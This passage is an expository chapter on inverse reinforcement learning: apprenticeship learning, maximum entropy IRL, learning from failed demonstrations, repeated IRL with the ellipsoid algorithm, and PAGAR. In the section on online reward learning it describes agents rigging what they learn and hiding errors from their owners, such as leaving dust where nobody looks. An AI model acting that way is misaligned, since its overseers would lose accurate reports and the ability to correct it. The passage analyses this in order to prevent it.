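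An engineer who stopped there and treated these weights as the recovered reward would have reproduced the original failure. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the true reward. It returns a list of policies, and a person can pick an acceptable one. Alternatively, the agent can choose a policy at random before each run, in proportions that match the demonstrators. The boat would then loop in 10% of runs and drift in another 10%, copying the demonstrators' mistakes along with their successes.

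They also prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds and that a limited number of demonstrations is enough. With k features, the learner comes within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m is at least

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

With 15 features, 95% confidence and an allowed error of 10% of the largest possible total for one feature, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations. This is for the worst case, and far fewer can be enough in practice. In a driving simulator with 15 features, Abbeel and Ng gave the learner one two-minute drive in each of five styles, and it visibly reproduced all five. The car moved at a fixed speed, faster than all the others, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The table gives the collision results for three of the styles.

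| Style | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Learned weight for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.234 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.009 |

The first two weights make sense. The third is slightly positive even though the driver didn't care about collisions either way, which fits the warning that the weights themselves come with no guarantee.

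### The noisily rational demonstrator

The ten boat runs are a problem for any method that assumes perfect demonstrations. Looping, racing and drifting can all be optimal only if they earn the same reward, which requires 1.2w₁ = w₁ + w₂ = 0. Both weights must then be zero, which makes every behavior optimal and gives no information about which is better.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assuming that people usually choose good runs but sometimes choose worse ones. If f is the list of a run's feature totals, and w·f is its return, the probability of the run is

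P(run) = exp(w·f) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible runs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, demonstrator. Two runs with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra point of return makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. The size of the weights therefore has a meaning it lacks for a perfect demonstrator. Doubling them all leaves the best run unchanged but describes a person who chooses it more consistently.

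The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many different mixtures of runs can have the same average features as the demonstrations, and some favour particular runs without any basis in the features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread one that matches the averages. That mixture always has the exponential form above.

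An older model applies the exponential rule to each action instead of each whole run, which can produce different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One has its own road out of A, while the other two share a road before they split. The older model divides the probability equally at each junction, so it gives the first route 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. With the older model, the route with the highest reward may not be the most likely one, so a learner could mistake the layout of the roads for a driver's preference.

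To find the weights, the method maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to all the demonstrations together. It is easier to work with the average logarithm:

L(w) = w·(average demonstrated features) − ln Z

The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

average demonstrated features − average features expected under the current weights

If the demonstrators finish more often than the model predicts, the weight for finishing goes up. When the demonstrators' feature averages equal the model's, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing. In deterministic environments, L has no local maxima below the global maximum where the search could get stuck. Matching the averages also preserves Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the learner does as well as the demonstrators on their true reward, provided that reward is a weighted sum of the features.

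The expected features are the hard part, because the number of possible runs grows exponentially. Fifty junctions with three exits each already allow about 7 × 10²³ routes. The algorithm avoids listing them:

1. Start with guessed weights and calculate the reward of each state.
2. Work backwards from the end. For each state, add up the exponentiated returns of all the ways to continue, using the sums already calculated for the states that come next.
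3. Divide the sum for each action by the sum for its state to get the probability of that action.
4. Work forwards from the start to calculate how often someone who acted with these probabilities would visit each state.
5. Multiply the visits by the states' features, compare the totals with the demonstrations, update the weights and go back to step 2.

In each round, the algorithm solves a reinforcement learning problem and compares the result with what people did. If actions have random effects, it also assumes that this randomness has little influence on people's choices.

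### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. Over 12 weeks, GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, which the researchers divided into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or circular. They used a fifth of the remaining trips to learn the weights and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

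Each of more than 300,000 road segments was a state, and the more than 900,000 transitions at junctions were the actions. The 22 features covered the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the kind of turn. Trips had different destinations, but the researchers assumed drivers weigh these features the same way wherever they are going, so one set of weights could serve for all trips. To save time, they compared each recorded route only with other reasonably good routes.

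Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from only its start and destination. The simplest model chose the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for weights that make the recorded routes better than all others by a clear margin. The researchers used the older action-based model in two ways, predicting either its most likely route or the route that scored best under its weights.

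| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum entropy was best on both measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The average log probability of a real route was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the action-based model, so a typical route was about 2.9 times (e^1.06) as likely under maximum entropy.

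The learned reward matched 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than "take the fastest route", the kind of proxy reward that a designer might write by hand. It beat the best competing model by only about one point, though, and all the models missed at least a fifth of the distance. Nobody knows the drivers' true reward, so the experiment could only test predictions. It did not test whether an agent that maximised the learned reward would drive well, or whether the weights would still work in a city with different roads.

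The same approach can predict where a driver is going, because a route that makes sense for one destination is wasteful for another. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used data from 25 taxi drivers to predict their next turns, routes and destinations.

### Recovering the boat's reward

With only ten boat demonstrations, we can follow the whole calculation. When both weights are zero, the three courses are equally likely, so the expected features are 2.2/3 ≈ 0.73 for targets and 1/3 ≈ 0.33 for finishing. The demonstrations average 0.92 and 0.8, and the difference gives the first gradient, (0.19, 0.47). The table shows the results when each update adds the whole gradient to the weights.

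| Updates | Weight for targets | Weight for finishing | Loop | Race | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 26% | 55% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.38 | 1.48 | 17% | 71% | 11% |
| In the limit | 0 | 2.08 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The weight for targets rises at first because people who race also hit targets. It falls once the weight for finishing is large enough to explain the racing.

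The final weights can also be found directly. Looping and drifting are equally common, so their returns must be equal and 1.2w₁ = 0. Racing is eight times as common as drifting, so w₁ + w₂ = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The recovered reward therefore gives nothing for targets and 2.08 for finishing. A boat that maximises it will race every time, which is better than the demonstrators did. It will race no matter how long it could stay in the lagoon, whereas the hand-written finishing bonus had to grow with that time.

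This last advantage depends on just one demonstration. If two people had looped and seven had raced, the weights would be 0.58 for targets and 1.37 for finishing. The boat would still race in the original lagoon, but it would loop in a lagoon where it had time to hit 34 targets, because looping would score 1.96 and racing 1.95. Under the noisily rational model, the second looper counts as evidence that people care about targets, even if that person just got lost.

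### When the demonstrations leave out the loop

Now suppose the people demonstrated on a course without a lagoon. Nine raced and one drifted. The model has to make racing nine times as likely as drifting, so

w₁ + w₂ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20

Every pair of weights with this sum fits the demonstrations equally well, because on this course the boats that hit targets are exactly the boats that finish. The pairs behave very differently once there is a lagoon:

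| Weights (targets, finishing) | Race | Loop | What the boat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.20) | 2.20 | 0 | Races |
| (1.10, 1.10) | 2.20 | 1.32 | Races |
| (2.20, 0) | 2.20 | 2.64 | Loops |

The old failure returns with the last pair, as it does whenever the weight for targets is above 1.83. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, since 900 races and 100 drifts lead to the same equation.

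The algorithm still has to return one pair of weights, and its choice depends on details unrelated to what people want. Starting from zero, it increases both weights equally and ends at (1.10, 1.10), so the boat races. But if the designer counts targets singly instead of in tens, the targets feature is ten times as large and its weight changes ten times as fast. The algorithm then ends at about 0.22 per target and 0.02 for finishing. Racing still scores 2.20, but looping scores 2.61. Both versions match the demonstrations perfectly, so a designer who checked only the fit would have no reason to prefer either.

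The solution is to collect demonstrations in which hitting targets and finishing the course require different behaviour. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, when a demonstrator's choices include some randomness, demonstrations in one environment do not identify the reward, even if they reveal the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. Demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can identify it. For the boat, a second set of demonstrations from a course with a lagoon would be enough, as the first ten demonstrations showed.

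Even then, the method needs an occasional demonstration of looping. If nine people race past the lagoon, one drifts and nobody loops, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight for targets falls towards minus infinity and the weight for finishing rises to compensate. The designer has to limit the size of the weights to get an answer. The resulting boat would race, but its reward would penalise hitting any target, which could cause trouble in another game.

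### Learning from failed runs

An agent that keeps failing produces many examples of what its designers don't want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson introduced what they believe was the first IRL method to learn from both successes and failures.

They wanted a policy whose average features match the successful runs and differ from the failed ones. Their method maximises

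(entropy of the policy) + Σ θₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ θₖ²

where zₖ is the policy's average for feature k minus the average in the failed runs, and θₖ controls how much that difference counts. The policy must still match the successful runs exactly. The solution is a reward with two sets of weights added together, one for successes and one for failures:

- The success weights change by the usual maximum-entropy update, demonstrated features minus expected features.
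- The failure weights are (the policy's features − the failed runs' features) / λ.

If the policy finishes more often than the failed runs did, finishing gets a positive failure weight, which pushes the policy further from those runs. A smaller λ gives the failures more influence. Because the failure weights can jump from one round to the next, Shiarlis and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ, so that the failures have little influence, and lowering it gradually.

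Adding a single failed run can correct the learned reward in the ambiguous boat example. Suppose the algorithm starts from weights of (2, 0), because the designers' first guess was the game's own score. With only the nine races and one drift, it ends at (2.10, 0.10), which gives the loop a higher reward than the race, 2.52 to 2.20. The failed run comes from a boat that started near the lagoon and looped, with features of (1.2, 0). When it is included with λ = 1, the weights end at (1.77, 0.42), and the race has a slightly higher reward than the loop, 2.20 to 2.13. With λ = 0.5, the weights end at (1.28, 0.92), and the gap widens to 2.20 to 1.53.

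A failed run usually gets some things right, which makes it harder to interpret than a success. Shiarlis and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. They compared three situations:

- **Contrasting.** Successful runs reach the target and avoid the obstacle, while failed runs seek out the obstacle.
- **Overlapping.** Failed runs hit the obstacle but also reach the target.
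- **Complementary.** Successful runs only show how to reach the target, and failed runs only show collisions.

The method achieved a higher return than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL in all three cases, measured by the reward used to produce the successful runs. In the contrasting case, it kept its lead when the successful runs came from 2,000 starting positions instead of five, while the failed runs still came from five. Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle and the new method learned a low one, which helps explain the lead. The new method avoided collisions better than ordinary IRL only in the complementary case. This is because in the other two, either the successful runs already showed the robot what to avoid or the failed runs had the same goal as the successful ones.

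The researchers also used a real telepresence robot, which had to approach one person while keeping a polite distance from another. An expert drove it 47 times to record the good runs. For safety, they recorded the 59 failed runs in a simulator, deliberately making the robot run into people, follow them or stand too close. Since nobody knew the true reward for politeness, they used ordinary IRL to learn one reward from the good runs and another from the bad ones. They treated these two rewards as the truth, generated new runs from them and tested which method recovered them better. The new method did clearly better, but this shows only that it can recover a reward that IRL produced. Nobody tested whether people found the resulting robot polite.

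*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang) uses failures to rule out rewards. In the boat example, knowing that racing is better than looping rules out every pair of weights with w₂ ≤ 0.2w₁, which is half of all possible pairs. The method builds constraints of this form from failed demonstrations and keeps a probability distribution over the remaining rewards.

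Failures can also show where a new demonstration would be most useful. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a person demonstrates a whole task once or twice and divides it into stages. If the task is parking a car, for example, one stage might be reaching the point where the car has to turn. The agent then tries each stage, and the person gives new demonstrations only for the stages where it struggles. The agent also learns the reward from its own failed attempts, using the update that Shiarlis and colleagues derived. In path-planning tasks, this method needed only a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary IRL did.

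All these methods need someone to sort runs into successes and failures. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, ask for a ranking instead, and none of the runs has to be good. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network so that higher-ranked runs get higher returns. If two runs have returns A and B, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

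exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

The all-zero reward gives every pair a probability of 50%, so a single ranked pair is evidence against it. T-REX can also learn which features improve from bad runs to mediocre ones and extrapolate the trend. In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, its agents often scored more than twice as high as the best run they had learned from. Maximum-entropy IRL instead fits a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the agent's performance depends on the demonstrator's.

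### What "failure" means in failure-aware IRL

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) applies IRL to language models with a method called failure-aware IRL. The "failures" are mainly pairs of texts that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These are mistakes by the reward model during IRL, and the language model may have done its task perfectly.

The researchers trained small language models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover this reward from the models' writing. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired a text from before training with one from after, and counted the later text as preferred. Ordinary IRL treats all these pairs equally. Failure-aware IRL adds a second set of weights that trains only on the failures and must separate each pair by a larger margin. It starts with obvious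 mistakes and moves on to less obvious ones.

Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter margins leave fewer rewards that fit the data, but this is little evidence that they reduce ambiguity. If a linear reward already ranks every pair correctly, scaling up all its weights by the same factor can make it meet a larger margin without changing any ranking. Stricter margins can also do harm if a pair is mislabelled, for example because the later text is the more toxic one.

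The practical results are better. After a model was retrained on the reward recovered by failure-aware IRL, about 6% of its texts were toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the true reward. Out of 10,000 online comments, failure-aware IRL correctly classified 1,001 that ordinary IRL got wrong, while ordinary IRL correctly classified 457 that failure-aware IRL got wrong.

It is less clear that the method comes closer to the original reward. The table compares the maximum-entropy versions. The ranking score is the probability that a reward rates a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. A smaller distance means a closer match to the true reward.

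| Method | Ranking score | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 88.5% | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, failures found with toxicity labels | 90.9% | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, failures found from the reward's own scores | 92.2% | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues say the version in the last row has the smallest distance, but in their own figures its distance is larger than that of ordinary IRL. Although this version is the best at telling toxic from non-toxic text, it is the worst match to the reward that produced the behaviour. Only the version with toxicity labels, which come from outside the recovered reward, improved on ordinary IRL by both measures.

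## One demonstration for each failure: repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Many demonstrations show an agent things it can already do. People would save time if they let the agent work and gave a demonstration only when it got something wrong. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) ask how many demonstrations this would take. They prove that the number has a limit, even if the tasks never end and an opponent picks them.

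### The protocol

Amin and colleagues split the reward into a hidden part, θ\*, which covers what the person cares about in every task, and a known part, R, which is specific to the current task. For example, R might reward a self-driving car for parallel parking, while θ\* covers not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The person wants the policy with the highest return under θ\* + R.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, and each hidden weight lies between −1 and 1. Let x be the list of a policy's average features, scaled so that their absolute values sum to at most 1. The policy's return is then (θ\* + R)·x. Each round goes as follows:

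1. A new task arrives. The agent knows its dynamics and its R.
2. The agent proposes a policy, with features x.
3. The person compares it with the best policy, with features x\*. The loss is (θ\* + R)·(x\* − x).
4. If the loss is no more than a tolerance ε, the person does nothing. Otherwise the agent has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy, which gives the agent x\*.

The person has to judge only whether the loss is above ε, not how large it is.

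### When two rewards are the same

Because of reward ambiguity, no single task can identify θ\*, but some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and colleagues call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment and with any added task reward. They prove that this happens exactly when the rewards differ by the same constant in every state.

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. Conversely, suppose θ − θ′ is larger in state j than in state i, and the task reward is R = −θ′. Under θ′ + R every reward is zero, so every policy is optimal. Under θ + R, state j has a higher reward than state i. If the agent starts in i and can either stay there or move to j for good, only moving is optimal, so this task distinguishes the two rewards.

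*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) had used a definition without task rewards, under which multiplying a reward by a positive number also makes no difference. A known task reward fixes the scale. For example, two drivers who value courtesy at 0.1 and at 1 behave identically if nothing else matters, but only the second would give up a parking bonus of 0.5 to be courteous.

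### The ellipsoid algorithm

The agent keeps track of which hidden rewards are still possible, using an ellipsoid, which is a stretched or squashed ball:

1. Start with the cube of all weights between −1 and 1, and enclose it in the smallest ball, which has radius √d.
2. Use the centre c as the current estimate of θ\*, and propose the best policy for c + R.
3. If the person is satisfied, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
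4. After a mistake, cut the ellipsoid through its centre and keep the half where (θ − c)·(x\* − x) ≥ 0.
5. Enclose this half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and go back to step 2 with its centre as the new estimate.

In the racing boat example, the known task reward is the game's score, with a weight of 1 for targets, counted in tens, and 0 for finishing. The person wants the boat to finish and doesn't care about targets, so the hidden weights are −1 for targets and 1 for finishing. The boat first races past the usual lagoon, where it has time to hit 12 targets, and later past one where it has time to hit 24.

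| Targets in lagoon | Estimated total weights (targets, finishing) | Return for looping | Return for racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | (1, 0) | 1.20 | 1.00 | Loops, first mistake |
| 12 | (0.91, 0.46) | 1.09 | 1.37 | Races |
| 24 | (0.91, 0.46) | 2.18 | 1.37 | Loops, second mistake |
| 24 | (0.42, 0.53) | 1.01 | 0.95 | Loops, third mistake |
| 24 | (0.10, 0.58) | 0.23 | 0.68 | Races |

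The first mistake rules out all hidden weights with w₂ < 0.2w₁, and the new ellipse has 77% of the area of the old circle. The boat still loops after the second demonstration, because a cut moves the estimate in the right direction but not always far enough. After the third, the boat races unless the lagoon has more than 70 targets. The features are too large for the scaling rule above, but dividing them all by 2.4 would fix that without changing the cuts.

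### Why the mistakes run out

The proof compares how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can get. When the agent makes a mistake, two inequalities hold:

(θ\* + R)·(x\* − x) > ε, because the loss is above the tolerance

(c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0, because the agent chose x as the best policy for c + R

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(θ\* − c)·(x\* − x) > ε

The left side is positive, so θ\* lies in the half that the agent keeps. The algorithm never removes the true reward.

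It also never removes a reward whose weights are all within ε/2 of the true ones. Any removed θ satisfies (θ − c)·(x\* − x) < 0, and subtracting this from the last inequality gives (θ\* − θ)·(x\* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x\* − x sum to at most 2, so at least one weight in θ must differ from the true weight by more than ε/2. The surviving rewards inside the starting cube therefore include a ball of radius ε/4, even if θ\* is in a corner of the cube.

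A standard result about ellipsoids states that each cut and re-enclosure multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). After M mistakes, the ellipsoid must still have room for the small ball. The constant in the formula for a ball's volume cancels, which leaves

(ε/4)^d ≤ (√d)^d × e^(−M/(2(d+1)))

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives the bound:

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

For 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound is 220 × ln 126.5, or about 1,065 mistakes, regardless of the number of tasks. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 adds about 507 mistakes, while doubling the number of features to 20 raises the bound to about 4,360. The number of states doesn't matter unless each state has its own unknown reward, in which case d is the number of states minus one. For a grid of 25 cells, d is 24 and the bound is about 6,330.

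The guarantee does not limit when the mistakes can happen. An agent could work perfectly for years on familiar tasks and then make hundreds of mistakes when the tasks change.

### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm must make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Suppose each hidden weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Each task offers a choice between one unit of a single feature and nothing, and an opponent sets the task reward so that the agent has a roughly even chance of choosing wrongly. Learning the correct choice halves the range in which that weight can lie. The first pass through all d features causes nearly d/2 mistakes, and the opponent can make about log₂(1/ε) passes before the remaining errors are too small to count as mistakes.

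For 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, their calculation guarantees an average of at least 5 mistakes, while the upper bound is 1,065. The two bounds are too far apart to give much idea of how many mistakes to expect in practice. For two features the upper bound is 48, and the boat made three mistakes on its two courses.

Later research has made more progress on online inverse optimisation, a closely related problem in which the learner sees the expert's choice after every recommendation. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner to a hospital resident who sees which treatment the senior physician picks but never hears why. Its algorithm keeps the total loss over any number of rounds below 12.75√d, where d is the number of features, if the hidden weights and the options are vectors of length at most 1. No learner can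 improve on this by more than a constant factor. An AI system built on Gemini 4 found the proof, which also has a machine-checked version in Lean. With 10 features, the total loss is at most about 40, so at most 403 recommendations can be worse than the expert's choice by more than 0.1. This figure is not directly comparable with 1,065, because the two papers scale the weights differently.

Amin and colleagues' bound grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so it allows an endless series of ever smaller mistakes. Kitaoka's *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) rules out such a series for problems with a margin. A problem has a margin if some fixed set of weights, not necessarily the true one, scores the right option above every other corner option by at least γ in every task. The total number of mistakes, including the smallest, then has a limit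 that does not depend on the number of rounds. Problems with whole-number quantities, linear constraints and a unique best option always have such a margin.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

An agent that can design its own tasks needs only on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are. Amin and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the agent can stay in its current state forever or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The person should stay if θ\*(s) + R(s) is positive and leave if it is negative. The agent can change R(s), so it can find θ\*(s) by binary search.

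For example, suppose the hidden reward in a state is 0.3:

| Task reward | Person's choice | Hidden reward lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stay | 0 and 1 |
| −0.5 | Leave | 0 and 0.5 |
| −0.25 | Stay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| −0.375 | Leave | 0.25 and 0.375 |

The midpoint, 0.3125, is within 0.1 of the true value, and four demonstrations are always enough for this accuracy. Each demonstration includes the person's choice in every state, so the agent can search for all the rewards at once.

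Few designers can rebuild the environment at will. If the environment is fixed and the agent can choose only the task reward, it may learn nothing about some combinations of weights. On the boat course without a lagoon, for example, the agent cannot learn whether the person values targets or finishing, whichever task reward it chooses.

### Few mistakes, but an unknown reward

An agent can also stop making mistakes without having found the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the agent can copy one demonstration and never fail again, but it will have learned almost nothing about what the person would want in other tasks. After its first mistake, the boat could have raced past the 12-target lagoon a thousand times, and it would still have looped in the larger one.

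Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, every weight in the estimated reward is within ε of its true value. But the agent can't tell when it has reached this point, because a task that would reveal a remaining error may never have come up. A long run without complaints is therefore good evidence that the reward works on tasks like the past ones, but weak evidence that it works on others. As in the theorem by Cao and colleagues, identifying the reward requires varied environments.

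### Starting where the agent went wrong

The protocol so far assumes that the person judges and demonstrates whole policies, averaged over every run they might produce. Real people see single runs, and a bad policy can do well in one by chance. In a more practical version, the person checks each action. An action is an error if it loses more than ε in value compared with the best available action, even if the agent acts optimally afterwards. After an error, the person takes over from the state where it happened.

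A demonstration from the start of the task might never reach that state. If the vacuum gets stuck under the sofa, an owner who steers it from the dock will probably avoid the sofa, so the recording won't show how to get out. Comparing two complete runs can also introduce bias, because the person may get less reward on a fresh run than the agent did on the run with the error, in which case the cut could remove the true reward.

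Even from the right state, one run is a noisy sample of what the person would do on average. The algorithm therefore collects a batch of errors, averages the demonstrations and makes a single cut. Batching makes the guarantee much weaker. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a later version in which each batch must contain more than 512/ε² errors, or 51,200 when the tolerance ε is 0.1. Smaller batches may well work in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

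### If the assumptions fail

The bound can serve as a test of its assumptions. If an agent with 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1 makes more than 1,065 mistakes, at least one assumption must be false. This test is very slow, and it doesn't show which assumption is false.

The algorithm assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. Suppose someone moves the sofa and the vacuum still plans with the old map. It gets stuck, the owner complains and demonstrates the task, and the algorithm cuts away half of the possible rewards, although the reward estimate may have been fine. The direction of the cut depends on where the planned route would lead according to the old map, so the cut can remove the true reward. Ng's advice to check the simulator first applies here too.

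The hidden reward must also stay the same. If the owners' goal changes after the dog arrives, the algorithm may have already removed the part of the cube that contains their new weights. Belogolovsky and colleagues allow the demonstrator's weights to vary around fixed values by at most (1 − γ)ε/(8k), where k is the number of state features. With three features, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a tolerance ε of 0.1, each weight can vary by about 0.0004 on a scale from −1 to 1.

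The demonstrated policy doesn't have to be optimal for the proof to work, as long as it beats the agent's by more than ε. A person who does worse than the agent, or who complains about a good policy, can cause the algorithm to remove the true reward. Gupta and colleagues report that their method tolerates such errors in online inverse optimisation. If the wrong answers violate the assumptions by a total of C, the loss grows by at most a constant times C, and the learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

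Amin and colleagues argue that an error the person fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for an awkward parking manoeuvre but not for hidden damage, as when the robot used too much force and scratched a patient's arm. If nobody notices the damage, the agent gets no correction and the count of mistakes stays low.

Belogolovsky and colleagues tested the ellipsoid algorithm in a driving simulator where the right balance between speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions depended on the situation. For example, an ambulance may leave the road to save time, but a bus should not. The algorithm eventually matched the expert, but it took more demonstrations than methods that adjust the weights gradually and reuse old demonstrations. The researchers left it out of their next experiments, on treating sepsis, partly because an expert has to monitor it constantly.

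### When the agent can influence what it learns

In the ellipsoid algorithm, the agent does as well as it can on the current task according to its current estimate of the reward, without considering how its actions will change later estimates. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that do consider this, and shows that they can gain by steering the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn.

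Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a robot on a small grid that has to find out whether it should become a banker or a doctor. It asks a parent, and the first answer it gets is final. A banker gets 10 for reaching some money, a doctor gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and every step subtracts 0.1. Until the robot asks, it gives each reward a weight of one half. The money, the stethoscope and the father are each one step away, and the mother is two steps away. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as the correct one.

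They compared this robot with one that maximises the reward the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asks her.

| What the parents would answer | What the first robot does | Return by its own reckoning | Return by the mother's answer | Second robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
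| Each equally likely to give either answer | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the robot's model already predicts the mother's answer, but the banker reward counts in full only after she gives it. The robot therefore spends four steps on a visit that lowers its return under both rewards. In the second case, asking would replace a half share of the banker reward with the doctor reward, so the robot avoids both parents.

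Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. The first two cases fail this condition because the robot can choose what it will learn. The third meets it because both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but the robot still asks the wrong parent because doing so saves two steps.

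A stricter condition rules this out too. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience does no more than show which environment it is in:

P(reward | experience) = Σ P(reward | environment) × P(environment | experience)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The fourth case meets this condition, because both parents report the same fact.

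The ellipsoid estimate is riggable by these definitions, because the expected estimate after the task depends on what the boat does. If the boat races and the person is satisfied, the estimate doesn't change, but if the boat loops, a complaint can move the estimate towards finishing. This dependence is harmless as long as the agent considers only the present task. An agent that planned across tasks could do better by its own estimate if it hid its errors, for example by leaving dust where the owners won't look.

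Armstrong and colleagues propose the remedy that the second robot uses. The designers choose a default policy, such as going straight to the mother, and define the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. The agent's real actions can provide evidence about this reward but cannot change it. The designers have to settle the default policy, and what counts as asking, before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues warn that the learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can still modify it while the agent runs.

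## When the recovered reward fails the task again

Replacing a faulty reward with one recovered from demonstrations can produce another failing agent, because the policy that maximises the best-fitting reward may still not do the task. Zhou and Li's method for this problem, Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), trains the agent on a set of rewards that explain the demonstrations reasonably well, instead of on the best one alone.

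Reward ambiguity is one reason why the best-fitting reward can be wrong. Another is that people may give the demonstrations in an environment that behaves differently from the agent's. Zhou and Li cite a result by Viano and colleagues from 2021, which limits how much true return an agent trained on the recovered reward can lose compared with the demonstrator:

loss ≤ 2γ r_max D / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step, and D is the largest difference between the two environments in the probability of what happens next. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 19,800 r_max D. Since no two returns can differ by more than 200 r_max, the limit is uninformative once D reaches about 0.01. Zhou and Li argue that too few demonstrations can cause the same kind of problem, because a small sample misrepresents how the environment behaves.

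### A task that the best-fitting reward gets wrong

The main example is small enough to work out by hand. An agent chooses once between two actions, and the rest is random. Action 1 always leads to state B and never to state A. Action 2 always leads to A. From A, the agent stays with probability 1/5, moves to B with probability 1/5, and otherwise misses B. The task is to visit A and B, each with a probability of at least 0.5, within five steps.

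Let p be the probability of choosing action 2. The agent visits A only after action 2, so p must be at least 1/2. After action 2, it still reaches B in time with probability

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 = 31/125

The requirement for B is therefore (1 − p) + (31/125)p ≥ 1/2, which means that p can be at most 125/188, or about 0.665. (Zhou and Li gave 125/178 in the main text of an earlier version, but their own appendix derives 125/188.)

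The candidate rewards give ω for each step in A and 1 − ω for each step in B, with ω between 0 and 1. Under maximum-entropy IRL, ω = 1 fits the demonstrations best. An agent that maximises this reward always chooses action 2, reaches B only 24.8% of the time and fails the task.

No other value of ω would have solved the problem. The return is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 unless it is constant. Both of these policies fail the task, because the agent never visits A at p = 0 and rarely reaches B at p = 1. If the return is constant, failing policies score as high as successful ones. This argument holds for every reward that depends only on the current state and action, so no such reward can express this task. Abel and colleagues proved that such tasks exist.

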